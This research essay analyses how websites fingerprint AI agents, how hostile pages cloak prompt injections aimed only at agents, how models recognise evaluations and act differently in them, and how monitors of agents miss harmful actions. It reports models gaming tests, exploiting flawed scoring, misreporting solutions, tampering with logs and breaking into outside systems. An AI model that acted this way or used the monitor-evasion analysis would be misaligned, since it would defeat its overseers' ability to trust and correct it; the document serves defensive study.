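Two studies from June 2026 also looked at the network connection. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, its first message lists the encryption methods it supports. The contents and order of that message depend on the software, so a server can check whether they match the browser named in the user agent.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six AI agents and six older tools to test sites with nine sets of defences. These ranged from a robots.txt file to CAPTCHAs, computational puzzles and Cloudflare's free tools. A visit counted as a success only if the agent submitted a form containing a number that the site generated anew for each page. Some agents got past every defence. The researchers could still tell all six agents apart from people and from one another by the connection, the request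 and the browser's traits, without watching what the visitor did on the page.

*FP-Agent* also found that measures meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect. Skyvern, for example, replaced its real time zone and screen size with fixed values, which set it apart from the other agents on the same computer. The altered traits probably no longer fitted the unaltered ones, as in the fake traffic that Venugopalan and colleagues studied.

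In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined signals from a visitor's connection with signals from its behaviour. They designed pages to reveal how a visitor reads them. On one page, a button appears only when the pointer is over a certain panel. An agent that works from screenshots has to move the pointer to discover the button, but one that reads the page's code may find it without doing so. Another page is a quiz whose answers are labelled differently in the code and on the screen, so a visitor's choice shows which it relied on.

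The next table compares the three studies.

| | *FP-Agent* | Fayolle and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Other automated visitors | None | 6 scrapers and automation tools | 3 crawlers |
| Human comparison | 56 students on their own computers | The researchers' own computers | People given the same instructions as the agents |
| Signals | Browser, behaviour | Connection, request, browser | Request timing, connection, request, behaviour |
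| Result | F1 of 1 with both kinds of signal | Distinguished every agent | 100% accuracy |

The studies differ on whether a website needs to watch behaviour to recognise AI agents. Fayolle and colleagues recognised agents without doing so, but Kang and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini had almost identical connections and differed in how they used the mouse and keyboard. The need may depend on the agent, because one that controls an ordinary copy of Chrome should open connections much as Chrome does, which leaves a website little to detect until the agent acts.

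A site needs time to identify an agent by its behaviour. The classifier built by Kang and colleagues had an F1 score of just over 60% after three requests, and the one in *FP-Agent* needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance with both kinds of signal. A site that decides at the first request has to rely on weaker evidence.

High accuracy is also easier to achieve with six or seven agents than on a busy public website, where companies change their agents without notice. The human comparison in the study by Fayolle and colleagues is especially narrow. It used only a handful of researchers' computers, so it can't show how often a site would mistake someone with an old phone or an unusual browser for an agent.

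### Honest reasons to recognise an agent

Website owners may want to stop agents that try stolen passwords or buy up tickets for resale. They may also want to count human visitors accurately, control server costs, or charge AI companies for access. Some will want to admit only certain automated visitors. A newspaper, for example, might turn away crawlers that collect training data but welcome an agent that a subscriber has sent to find an article.

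Agents can identify themselves to websites. Under a system called Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key, so a website can verify which company's agent is visiting. A signature is much harder to fake than a user agent string. But agents don't have to take part, and four of the seven in *FP-Agent* did not.

Some websites already defend themselves by sending suspected bots different content. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth leads them to AI-written decoy pages that waste their time and computing power. This split view is hard to call an attack, though an agent working for a legitimate customer might end up reading the decoys.

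### Hostile pages meant only for agents

A hostile website can use the same signals. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes an attack on AI agents that follow instructions they find on a web page, a weakness known as indirect prompt injection. Zychlinski set up an internal test site that showed people ordinary technical documentation. When the site detected an agent, it instead displayed a request for a secret key from the user's computer, as if the key were needed to log in. The attack succeeded against the coding agent Cursor with all three AI models tested.

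This reverses the usual roles in cloaking. The agent is the victim, and a user who opens the same address to check it sees the harmless page. A security crawler that passes as a person also sees the harmless page, so the disguises that help it expose phishing sites would hide this attack from it. Zychlinski suggests that security services use decoy agents, which would visit sites as an agent does and raise an alarm when a site requests something it should not have.

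The experiment shows that the attack can work, but it involved one test site, one agent and three models from 2025, and the number of attempts isn't reported. It doesn't show that attackers are using the method. Zychlinski reports no cases from public websites and proposes a large-scale search of the web for them. The three fingerprinting studies don't show whether attackers do this either, because each sent agents to the researchers' own pages.

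Zychlinski also recommends that agents vary their fingerprints so that hostile sites cannot recognise them. Honest sites would then find it harder to recognise agents too, and Fayolle and colleagues' findings suggest that a clumsy disguise could make an agent more conspicuous. If an agent instead identifies itself openly with a signature, a shop can admit it as a customer's agent, but a hostile site can use the same signature to choose which page to send it.

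### Measuring test recognition

Test recognition, which developers usually call evaluation awareness, is an AI model's judgement that it is being evaluated and not in ordinary use. The clues come from the task itself, not from browser fingerprints.

Tests tend to contain such clues because testers look for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one in every 100,000 ordinary conversations, testers would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. To save effort, they build situations that invite misbehaviour, such as a programming task with an easy way to cheat. The model may recognise the test because the opportunity is suspiciously convenient.

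Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so the simplest way to measure recognition is to count how often that reasoning mentions a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, discusses its tests of unreleased models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

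Other models show the same tendency. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, says that the model mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

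The 96% figure is the share of tests in which the model considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than concluding that it was in one. Measuring how well the model can tell tests from ordinary use also requires the share of ordinary tasks in which it considers the same possibility. If that share were 5%, the model would consider it about 19 times as often in tests and would be distinguishing them well. At 90%, it would suspect a test nearly everywhere, and its suspicion would carry hardly any information about whether it was in one.

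A model's written reasoning can also omit that it has recognised a test. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching, and shorter reasoning gives testers fewer chances to see that a model suspects a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview from June 2026, describes cases in which Anthropic's Mythos recognised a test without mentioning it. Researchers found these cases with interpretability tools, which examine the numbers a neural network computes.

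Anthropic used such tools to assess Mythos 5.2 as well. An investigator examined the model's internal activity in each transcript of an automated behavioural test, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant there was no sign that the model recognised the test, 2 to 5 meant the evidence was weak or unconnected to anything the model did, and 6 or more meant the recognition was connected to a concrete choice. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to system card results quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

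The two figures for the same model, 96% and 43%, are compatible. The institute counted runs in which the model raised the possibility of a test, while Anthropic counted transcripts in which a judge linked the model's recognition of a test to a choice it made. The two organisations also used different tests. A reader who saw only one figure could badly misjudge how far to trust the model's test results.

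### Recognising a test and acting on it

Outside testers have treated a model's recognition of tests as a reason to distrust the results. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, saw so much test recognition in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. METR, another independent evaluator, named test recognition as its main concern about Anthropic's assessment of the same model.

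Their caution is justified, but recognising a test does not show that a model behaves differently in it. A driver who notices a speed camera may have been under the limit anyway. In the cloaking notation, recognition means that the signals s(c1) and s(c2) differ between a test and ordinary use. Behaviour changes only if the rule r also treats them differently. Similarly, a website that detects automation does not necessarily block it.

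The 43% figure covers a little more than recognition, since it requires recognition to be linked to a choice. But the choice might be harmless, such as telling the user that the scenario looks artificial, which Anthropic's published principles for Claude explicitly allow. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognition changes the model's behaviour. A judge's view that recognition influenced a choice also doesn't show what the model would have chosen without it.

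A simple calculation shows how much could depend on the answer. Let m be the rate of misbehaviour measured in a set of tests and a the share of tests in which recognition affects the model. Suppose that recognition prevents all misbehaviour in those tests, and that they would otherwise have been like the rest. The rate without recognition would then be

m / (1 − a)

If m is 2%, the rate would be 3.5% when a is 43% and 50% when a is 96%. If recognition has no effect on behaviour, the rate stays at 2% whatever a is. Even an exact measurement of recognition therefore leaves a wide range of possible rates.

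Comparing tests that a model recognised as tests with those it didn't will not reliably narrow the range, because crude tests are easier to recognise and may also be easier to behave well in. A model could misbehave less often in the tests it recognises even if recognition made no difference. To measure the effect, researchers have to change recognition while keeping the task the same, or compare tests with similar situations in real use.

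### Experiments on behaviour

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study for OpenAI, examines long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. It compares success rates in these tests with success rates for similar decisions in real use.

All six models did worse in the tests. A cloaking site does the opposite, and people commonly worry that models do too, behaving well only when they think somebody is checking. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. For example, a model might mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and push past a restriction that it would have respected in ordinary work.

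Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the test's actual objective or a false one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. For these models and tasks, then, the results depended on what the model believed the testers wanted. This is good evidence against using test recognition alone to measure how distorted results are. It doesn't show that the tests were sound, since their results differed from real use.

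*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that found a large effect in the more worrying direction. In it, peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In one of two conditions, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of attempts to 7%, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

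The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line announced a test but also hinted that the testers cared about behaviour, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that this hint may have mattered more than the announcement.

Even so, the rest of the experiment makes a change in behaviour more plausible. On a wider set of tasks built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task whose scoring happened to have flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them and misreported some of its solutions. peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. An evaluator who used only the purpose-built traps would have concluded that Fable 5.2 was much more honest than Opus 5.5.

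### Suppressing recognition inside the model

Researchers can also try to remove recognition without changing the prompt. They look for a direction v in the model's internal activity that separates test-like situations from others. While the model works, they replace its internal state h with

h − αv

where α sets how strongly they push against the direction. If the model then misbehaves more often on the same task, recognition may have been holding it back.

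When Anthropic suppressed test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic similarly reported in the system card for the later Opus 4.8 that hints of test recognition seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that suppression made the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from an operator, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

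These experiments are the most direct attempt to separate recognition from the task, but the direction v may represent more than recognition. Many tests contain suspicious or harmful requests, so a direction that separates tests from ordinary use could partly represent suspicion of the request. Pushing against it might then make the model less wary in general, and so more cooperative with misuse, even if the model had not been behaving well for the testers' benefit. Suppression may also be incomplete, so a small effect could mean that the model still recognised the test.

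The same notes estimate that Mythos Preview internally recognised about 29% of the transcripts as tests, and treat its behaviour in the other 71% as more reliable evidence. This is reasonable only to the extent that the tools detect recognition when it occurs. The 71% may also include milder situations, which the model was less likely to suspect because they gave it little temptation to misbehave.

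### Tests that resemble ordinary use

OpenAI has tried to make tests harder to recognise by taking them from real use. In a method called deployment simulation, it samples past conversations between users and a released model and gives them to a new model before release (TechNews, *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險*, 2026). The new model has fewer reasons to suspect a test because the requests came from real users. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the method alongside monitoring models during training and internal use.

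Serious misbehaviour may appear in very few realistic conversations, which is the problem artificial tests were meant to solve. These conversations also come from people using an earlier model, so if the new model would have replied differently at the start, the user's later messages no longer fit. The mismatch can be greater for an agent, because its first action may change the files or web pages it would see next, and the old record contains only what the earlier model found.

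## Lessons for monitors that watch an AI agent through one channel

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to open a link to a supplier's set-up guide and follow its instructions to change a settings file. A monitor checks the agent's work. Even on this short task, the monitor can be wrong in three ways, each with a different cause.

A monitor may open the agent's link itself to find out what the agent read. But a website that recognises agents can send the agent a page with an added instruction, such as copying a password into a file, and send the monitor the ordinary page. This is cloaking in the strict sense. Zychlinski's test site served different pages to agents and people in this way. The monitor's check would miss the instruction even if the agent hid nothing and the monitor judged the page it received correctly.

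A monitor that reads only tool calls can miss the effects of a script the agent runs. If a guide comes with a script and the agent runs it, the log shows only the command and that it succeeded. The entry is the same whether the script changed only a settings file or also sent the user's private keys to a stranger. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a script that uploads the keys and then does the work the task required.

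The agent may also act differently when it recognises a check. In a test, the company could plant a guide containing a suspicious instruction, and the agent might stop and ask before touching the file. In ordinary use, it might obey the same instruction. Even if the records of both runs are complete and correct, it is a mistake to use one to predict the other. An agent can also do worse in tests than in real use, as the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did.

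Let w be everything that happens in a run, and o(w) the part that the monitor sees through its channel. If a harmless run w1 and a harmful run w2 give o(w1) = o(w2), no monitor that reads only this channel can tell them apart. This is what happens with a hidden effect. It can happen even if no one recognises the monitor, so disguise, the crawler's main defence against cloaking, doesn't help. A fuller record does help with a hidden effect, but even a perfect record of a test doesn't establish what the agent does elsewhere.

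### Where the comparison with crawlers fails

A monitor that reads a stored log sends no request, so a website cannot recognise it and serve it a different page. The agent's operator controls the machine that received the original page and can keep a copy. Operators of security crawlers rarely have this advantage. Cloaking is therefore a danger mainly for monitors that fetch the page again.

The operator also has the agent itself and can rerun the same model on the same guide and file, without the suspicious instruction, to see whether the harmful change disappears. An investigator can't run this test on a phishing site that cloaks on its server, because the cloaking rule stays on the attacker's server.

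Replays vary, however. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of programming agents, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks under 12 configurations. Half of the configurations used a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable by removing chance from its choice of words. Success rates still varied from run to run at least as much as at the usual settings, because of factors such as rounding and the way servers group requests. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text.

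One agent in that study solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Scores on office work can also vary between runs. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that use business software, one model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

A single replay is therefore weak evidence about what caused an action, and even 20 replays can leave some doubt. Suppose the agent makes the harmful change in four of ten replays with the suspicious instruction and in none of ten without it. If the instruction made no difference, four harmful runs scattered at random among the 20 would all fall in the group with the instruction about 4.3% of the time. With 20 replays in each group, and eight harmful runs against none, the figure drops to about 0.16%.

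During a replay, the agent may also open a link that it did not open the first time. The operator then has no stored page to give it, and fetching the page live brings back the risk of substitution.

Logs also have gaps. An agent's own log usually records nothing smaller than a single action, and Bühler and colleagues point out that some model providers return the model's reasoning encrypted, so the operator can't read it. The agent may also be able to alter what it records. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident describes models trying to tamper with their message logs, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its monitors read. An obvious precaution is to keep the monitor's copy where the agent can't access it.

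### Six design lessons

The table below lists six lessons for people who design monitors. "Tested" means researchers have tried the measure and reported a result. "Inferred" means the lesson follows from the argument or from experience with web crawlers, without a direct test on agents.

| Lesson | Failure it mainly addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the content the agent received | Substituted page | Inferred, with one demonstration |
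| Record effects independently | Hidden effect | Tested on agents |
| Make checks resemble ordinary use | Different behaviour under a check | Partly tested on AI models |
| Vary every recognisable trait | Substituted page, different behaviour under a check | Tested on crawlers, inferred for agents |
| Compare differences with normal variation | All three | Tested on web pages and on agents' runs |
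| Test the monitor with planted cases | All three | Tested on agents |

### Keeping the page the agent received

The record should contain the text the model received, which may be shorter than the page the server sent. In one run that Bühler and colleagues describe, the agent asked for two files at once and got a truncated version. If the suspicious instruction in the set-up guide came after such a cut, the agent never received it, and a monitor that read the whole page would misidentify the cause of the agent's behavior. The operator therefore needs both versions, along with the time and the address the page came from.

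Once the operator has the agent's copy of the page, they can compare it with one fetched later under another identity. If the later copy of the guide lacks the instruction, the operator has reason to examine the site. This doesn't prove cloaking, because the supplier may have edited the guide between fetches.

The closest thing to a test is a demonstration in *AgentSight* by Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025). They asked a programming agent to build a project whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden command. The agent obeyed and sent a system file to an outside server. Their tool captured both the decrypted messages between the agent and its model and the activity on the machine. It reduced 521 events to 37, and a second language model concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal.

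The two kinds of record were more useful together than either would have been alone. A monitor watching only the machine would have seen a file access and a network connection, which are common in software work, while the agent's tool calls presented the command as a build step. But the demonstration used one planted attack and no harmless cases, so it doesn't measure how often a monitor would miss attacks or raise false alarms.

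### Recording effects independently

AgentSpy, built by Bühler and colleagues, runs an agent inside a virtual machine and records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. The record covers every program the agent starts, including those started by a script. The system checks these calls against fixed security rules, which forbid reading secret keys, changing files outside the agent's working folder, running programs from untrusted places, gaining extra privileges, and contacting servers that are not on an approved list.

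The researchers tested the rules on five kinds of attack hidden in scripts. They ran each task five times with an instruction to use the malicious script and five times without that instruction. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and the rules caught 14 of these. The rules raised no alarm in the 32 runs without an attack. By the 3/n rule, the true false-alarm rate per run could still be about 9%, or higher because the runs came from only five tasks.

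All four misses came from one attack, which was similar to the running example. The script changed a settings file inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work. The change would do harm only if the agent later used the new setting, so it broke none of the rules. Recording an effect is easier than judging it. In the set-up task, the agent is supposed to change the file, so a list of changed files can't separate a good change from a bad one. The monitor needs the file's contents before and after, and a description of what the change should have been. This last point is an inference, since the study did not test it.

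The same researchers also examined what a monitor can miss if it checks only the final result. They looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test of the finished work. In 16 of these, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, such as contacting an irrelevant web service. In six, the agent had read the files used to grade it.

Some effects are delayed. If the script schedules its change for midnight, a monitor has to connect a change on an idle machine with something the agent read that afternoon. AgentSight relies partly on timing and looks for effects within half a second of a model's reply. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each exchange with the model and passes the label on to the files, connections and programs that the resulting action touches. In its case studies, this method traced delayed attacks back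 to the exchange that caused them, but case studies don't show how often it would fail.

An independent record can also come from a system that wasn't built for monitoring. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. A company's file server or code repository may keep a similar history, which costs nothing extra to consult.

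### Tests that resemble ordinary use

If an agent cannot distinguish a planted task from a real one, its behaviour on planted tasks is a fair sample of its behaviour on similar real ones. This condition is hard to meet because a test differs from ordinary use in its surroundings as well as its wording, and the surroundings can greatly affect behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports an evaluation of how readily the company's models compromise computer infrastructure. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT.

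This result shows that a test with different software and instructions can measure what is practically a different agent. It does not show that the models recognised a test, because OpenAI's products give models standing instructions to stay within bounds, and those instructions could account for the whole drop. A company that wants to know how its agent handles set-up guides should test it with the instructions, tools and permissions it has in deployment.

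Varying only some traits of a test may achieve little, as Acharya and Vadrevu found for Google's crawler, which varied its network addresses far more than its fingerprints. The company's testers might invent a new supplier for every planted guide but always use the same nearly empty folder. An agent that had learned to associate that folder with tests could then recognise all of them. The traits also have to be consistent with each other, because a ten-year-old company whose files all date from this morning is an anomaly. These points about agents are inferred from crawlers, which are much simpler to disguise.

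An agent that has seen many realistic tests might more easily mistake a real system for another test. In its investigation of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was operating on the real internet. Developers who use realistic tests therefore also need to train the agent to behave as if its actions could have real consequences, and to isolate it in case it doesn't.

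### Differences and normal variation

A monitor that compares an agent's runs needs a baseline of normal variation, like the one that Invernizzi and colleagues used for web pages. Bühler and colleagues have tested a way to measure it. They list the commands, files and servers that each run used and calculate what share of the total each item accounts for. If p(r) and q(r) are the shares of item r in two runs, their similarity is

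Σ min(p(r), q(r)) / Σ max(p(r), q(r))

where each sum covers every item that appears in either run. The result is 1 for identical shares and 0 for runs with nothing in common. The researchers calculate it separately for commands, files and servers, and then take the average.

Across 77 tasks with one model, groups of three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60, compared with 0.30 for groups that included runs of a different task. With all three models combined, same-task groups scored higher than mixed groups in 92.2% of comparisons. Normal variation is therefore large but measurable, and a run that differs sharply from earlier runs of the same task is worth reviewing.

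But the comparison separates one task from another, which is much easier than separating a harmful run from a harmless one. Suppose the agent normally contacts the supplier's server ten times and no other server. In one run it makes the same ten contacts and also sends a private key to an unknown server once. The supplier's share of contacts falls from 1 to 10/11 and the unknown server's rises from 0 to 1/11, so the similarity for servers is (10/11) / (12/11), or about 0.83. Three runs of one task averaged only 0.74 for servers in a harmless example from Bühler and colleagues, so the run with the theft would look unusually consistent.

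A rule that forbids contact with unknown servers would catch the theft at once. Comparison with normal variation is better suited to behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, if that behaviour changes much of the run. The baseline must also come from trustworthy runs, because if the supplier's guide contained the harmful instruction from the start, the theft would be part of the normal pattern.

### Testing the monitor with planted cases

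A company can estimate how much its monitor misses by planting actions it knows are harmful, but the estimate depends heavily on which actions it plants. Tests of one widely used monitor show this. The monitor is a classifier in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it judges actions that a person would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic introduced auto mode partly because its agents had sometimes taken more initiative than users wanted, for example by deleting remote code branches after misreading an instruction.

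gu-log (2026), a technology blog, reproduces the results of Anthropic's own tests. The full system wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. The artificial cases were apparently easier. The figure for real cases is also uncertain, because nine misses out of 52 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

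A separate test had much worse results. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers built 128 scenarios from four routine maintenance tasks, such as cleaning up old code branches, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. The monitor missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81.0%) and wrongly stopped 22 of the other 111 (19.8%). A language model labelled the actions, with some human checking, so part of the gap between 17% and 81% may reflect disagreement about what the user had authorised.

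Nearly half of the misses were actions that never reached the third tier of the system's checks. Only 160 of the 253 actions reached that tier, where the monitor missed 70.3% of the actions it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 31.9% of the rest. Those rates imply 64 misses at the third tier, which leaves 51 among the actions that never got there. Improving the judgement at that tier would not have caught any of those 51. A planted case should therefore pass through the whole system, starting where the agent would start.

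Planted cases also tend to resemble known kinds of harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a monitor that looks for cheating, using examples its staff had found by hand. It treats the monitor's counts as a lower bound because the monitor may have missed other cases. Estimates of how common cloaking is can be too low for the same reason.

Tests of a monitor also need harmless planted cases. AgentSpy's control runs kept the malicious script in place and removed only the instruction to run it. The rules raised no alarms, which showed that they responded to actions rather than to the script's presence. For the set-up task, a good control would be a guide that includes an unusual but legitimate change to the file.

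### When two channels miss the same cases

A company that logs an AI agent's tool calls might add a log of changed files, expecting each channel to catch harmful actions that the other misses. If each channel misses 20% of harmful actions and the misses are independent, both miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of them.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases, a shared cause defeats both channels. Each still misses 20% overall, so its miss rate r in the remaining 90% of cases must satisfy

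0.10 + 0.90r = 0.20

which gives r = 1/9, or 11.1%. The chance that both miss is then

0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)² ≈ 11.1%

(The two results agree only by coincidence.) The combined system misses nearly three times as many harmful actions as it would if the two channels failed independently, although neither channel has become worse.

Adding a third channel with the same weakness lowers the joint miss rate only to about 10.1%, and no number of such channels can bring it below 10%. A third channel with a 20% miss rate that shares no cause of failure with the others would lower the joint rate to 2.2%. When a company chooses another channel, the channel's dependencies may matter more than its accuracy.

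Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. Both logs may come from software that the agent can switch off, or both may cover only the main machine while the harmful change happens on another. Two language models may read different logs but misunderstand the same misleading file name. Both monitors may also be absent from the same workload, as happened in the OpenAI incident, in which models under evaluation broke into outside systems in July 2026. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning and a separate system that reviewed their actions, but neither ran on those evaluations. An alert from ordinary security monitoring led to the discovery.

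OpenAI later ran its action-review system on recordings from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company also estimates that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. That estimate may be generous, because the company had improved its monitoring with hindsight. Nobody had switched on a classifier for that work in July, so a better one would have made no difference.

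OpenAI's technical report recommends several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another, along with sensors on the machines and automated probes that test whether the controls work. A company can also look for shared causes of misses by recording which channels catch each planted case. Out of 100 harmful cases, it should expect both channels to miss about four if their misses are independent, and about 11 in the example with a shared cause. Eleven joint misses would be very unlikely if the misses were independent, so a test of this size could reveal a shared cause.

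### False alarms when harm is rare

As with cloaking, even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose a monitor matched the 2016 cloaking detector, catching 82% of harmful actions and wrongly flagging 0.9% of harmless ones, and checked 100,000 actions of which 100 were harmful. It would catch 82 of the harmful actions but also flag about 899 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be right.

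If the company adds a second monitor with the same error rates, the new numbers depend on how it combines the two monitors. The next table assumes that they make mistakes independently.

| When to raise an alarm | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor flags the action | 82 | 899 | 8% |
| Either of two monitors flags it | 97 | 1,790 | 5% |
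| Both of two monitors flag it | 67 | 8 | 89% |

Requiring agreement nearly eliminates false alarms but lets a third of the harmful actions through. Anthropic's figures for auto mode show the same tradeoff. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of real tool calls and missed 6.6% of real unwanted actions. The full system wrongly flagged only 0.4% but missed 17%. One would expect this if the second stage reviews only what the first flags.

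Shared causes make this calculation wrong too. An engineer who legitimately replaces all the company's passwords might set off both monitors. If 0.3% of harmless actions set off both for reasons like this, requiring both to flag an action would leave about 300 false alarms instead of eight.

False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If each harmless action has an independent 0.9% chance of raising an alarm, a harmless run of 200 actions has an 84% chance of raising at least one. At the 0.4% rate in Anthropic's test, the chance is still 55%. A monitor that stops the agent at every alarm would interrupt most long tasks, so a company may prefer to have it stop only actions that are hard to undo. For the set-up task, the monitor could allow the change to the file, keep the old version, and hold back any attempt to send data out until someone has checked it.

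### Privacy and cost

Much of the detail that makes a record useful is also sensitive. The page an agent received may contain a customer's bank balance or a colleague's medical appointment. Zheng and colleagues' method captures decrypted messages between the agent and its model, so its store could hold every document the agent has read. An attacker might gain more by breaking into that store than by breaking into the agent.

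Keeping only a digest of each page, as Invernizzi and colleagues proposed for visitors' browsers, would reduce the exposure, but a reviewer couldn't read the suspicious instruction in a digest. One compromise is to keep full pages for a few days, delete them if no alarm follows, and keep the digests longer. Harm discovered after a month would then be harder to explain.

Limits on access also affect what a monitor can find. OpenAI uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs of misaligned behaviour, but only where users' settings allow the company to use their data to improve its models. This limit is reasonable, but it means that the results describe only those users, who may be less likely to be doing confidential work. A company could face the same problem if it exempted its legal department from monitoring and then assumed that its agents behaved there as they did elsewhere.

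Recording seems to add little computing time, though the measurements are rough. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9%, and Bao and colleagues put AgentLoupe's average overhead below 8%. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown in 12 comparisons, but the agents' run times varied so much that ten runs on each side could have revealed only large effects, not a slowdown of a few per cent. AgentSight's figure comes from only three runs of each task with the tool and three without, so it may mostly reflect the same kind of variation.

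Judging the record takes more computation than making it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the extra text its classifier processes for each tool call as small, and the company has stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for it. Replays use far more tokens, the word fragments that models process. The runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected averaged about 426,000 tokens each. At that rate, 20 replays with the suspicious guide and 20 without would use about 17 million tokens, so an operator would have to reserve replays for serious cases.

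People's time may be the tightest limit. At half an hour each, the 981 alarms in the example would take one person about 490 hours to examine. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A rule like that works only if such alerts are rare, and a company that can't make them rare enough will have to accept more interruptions or more misses.
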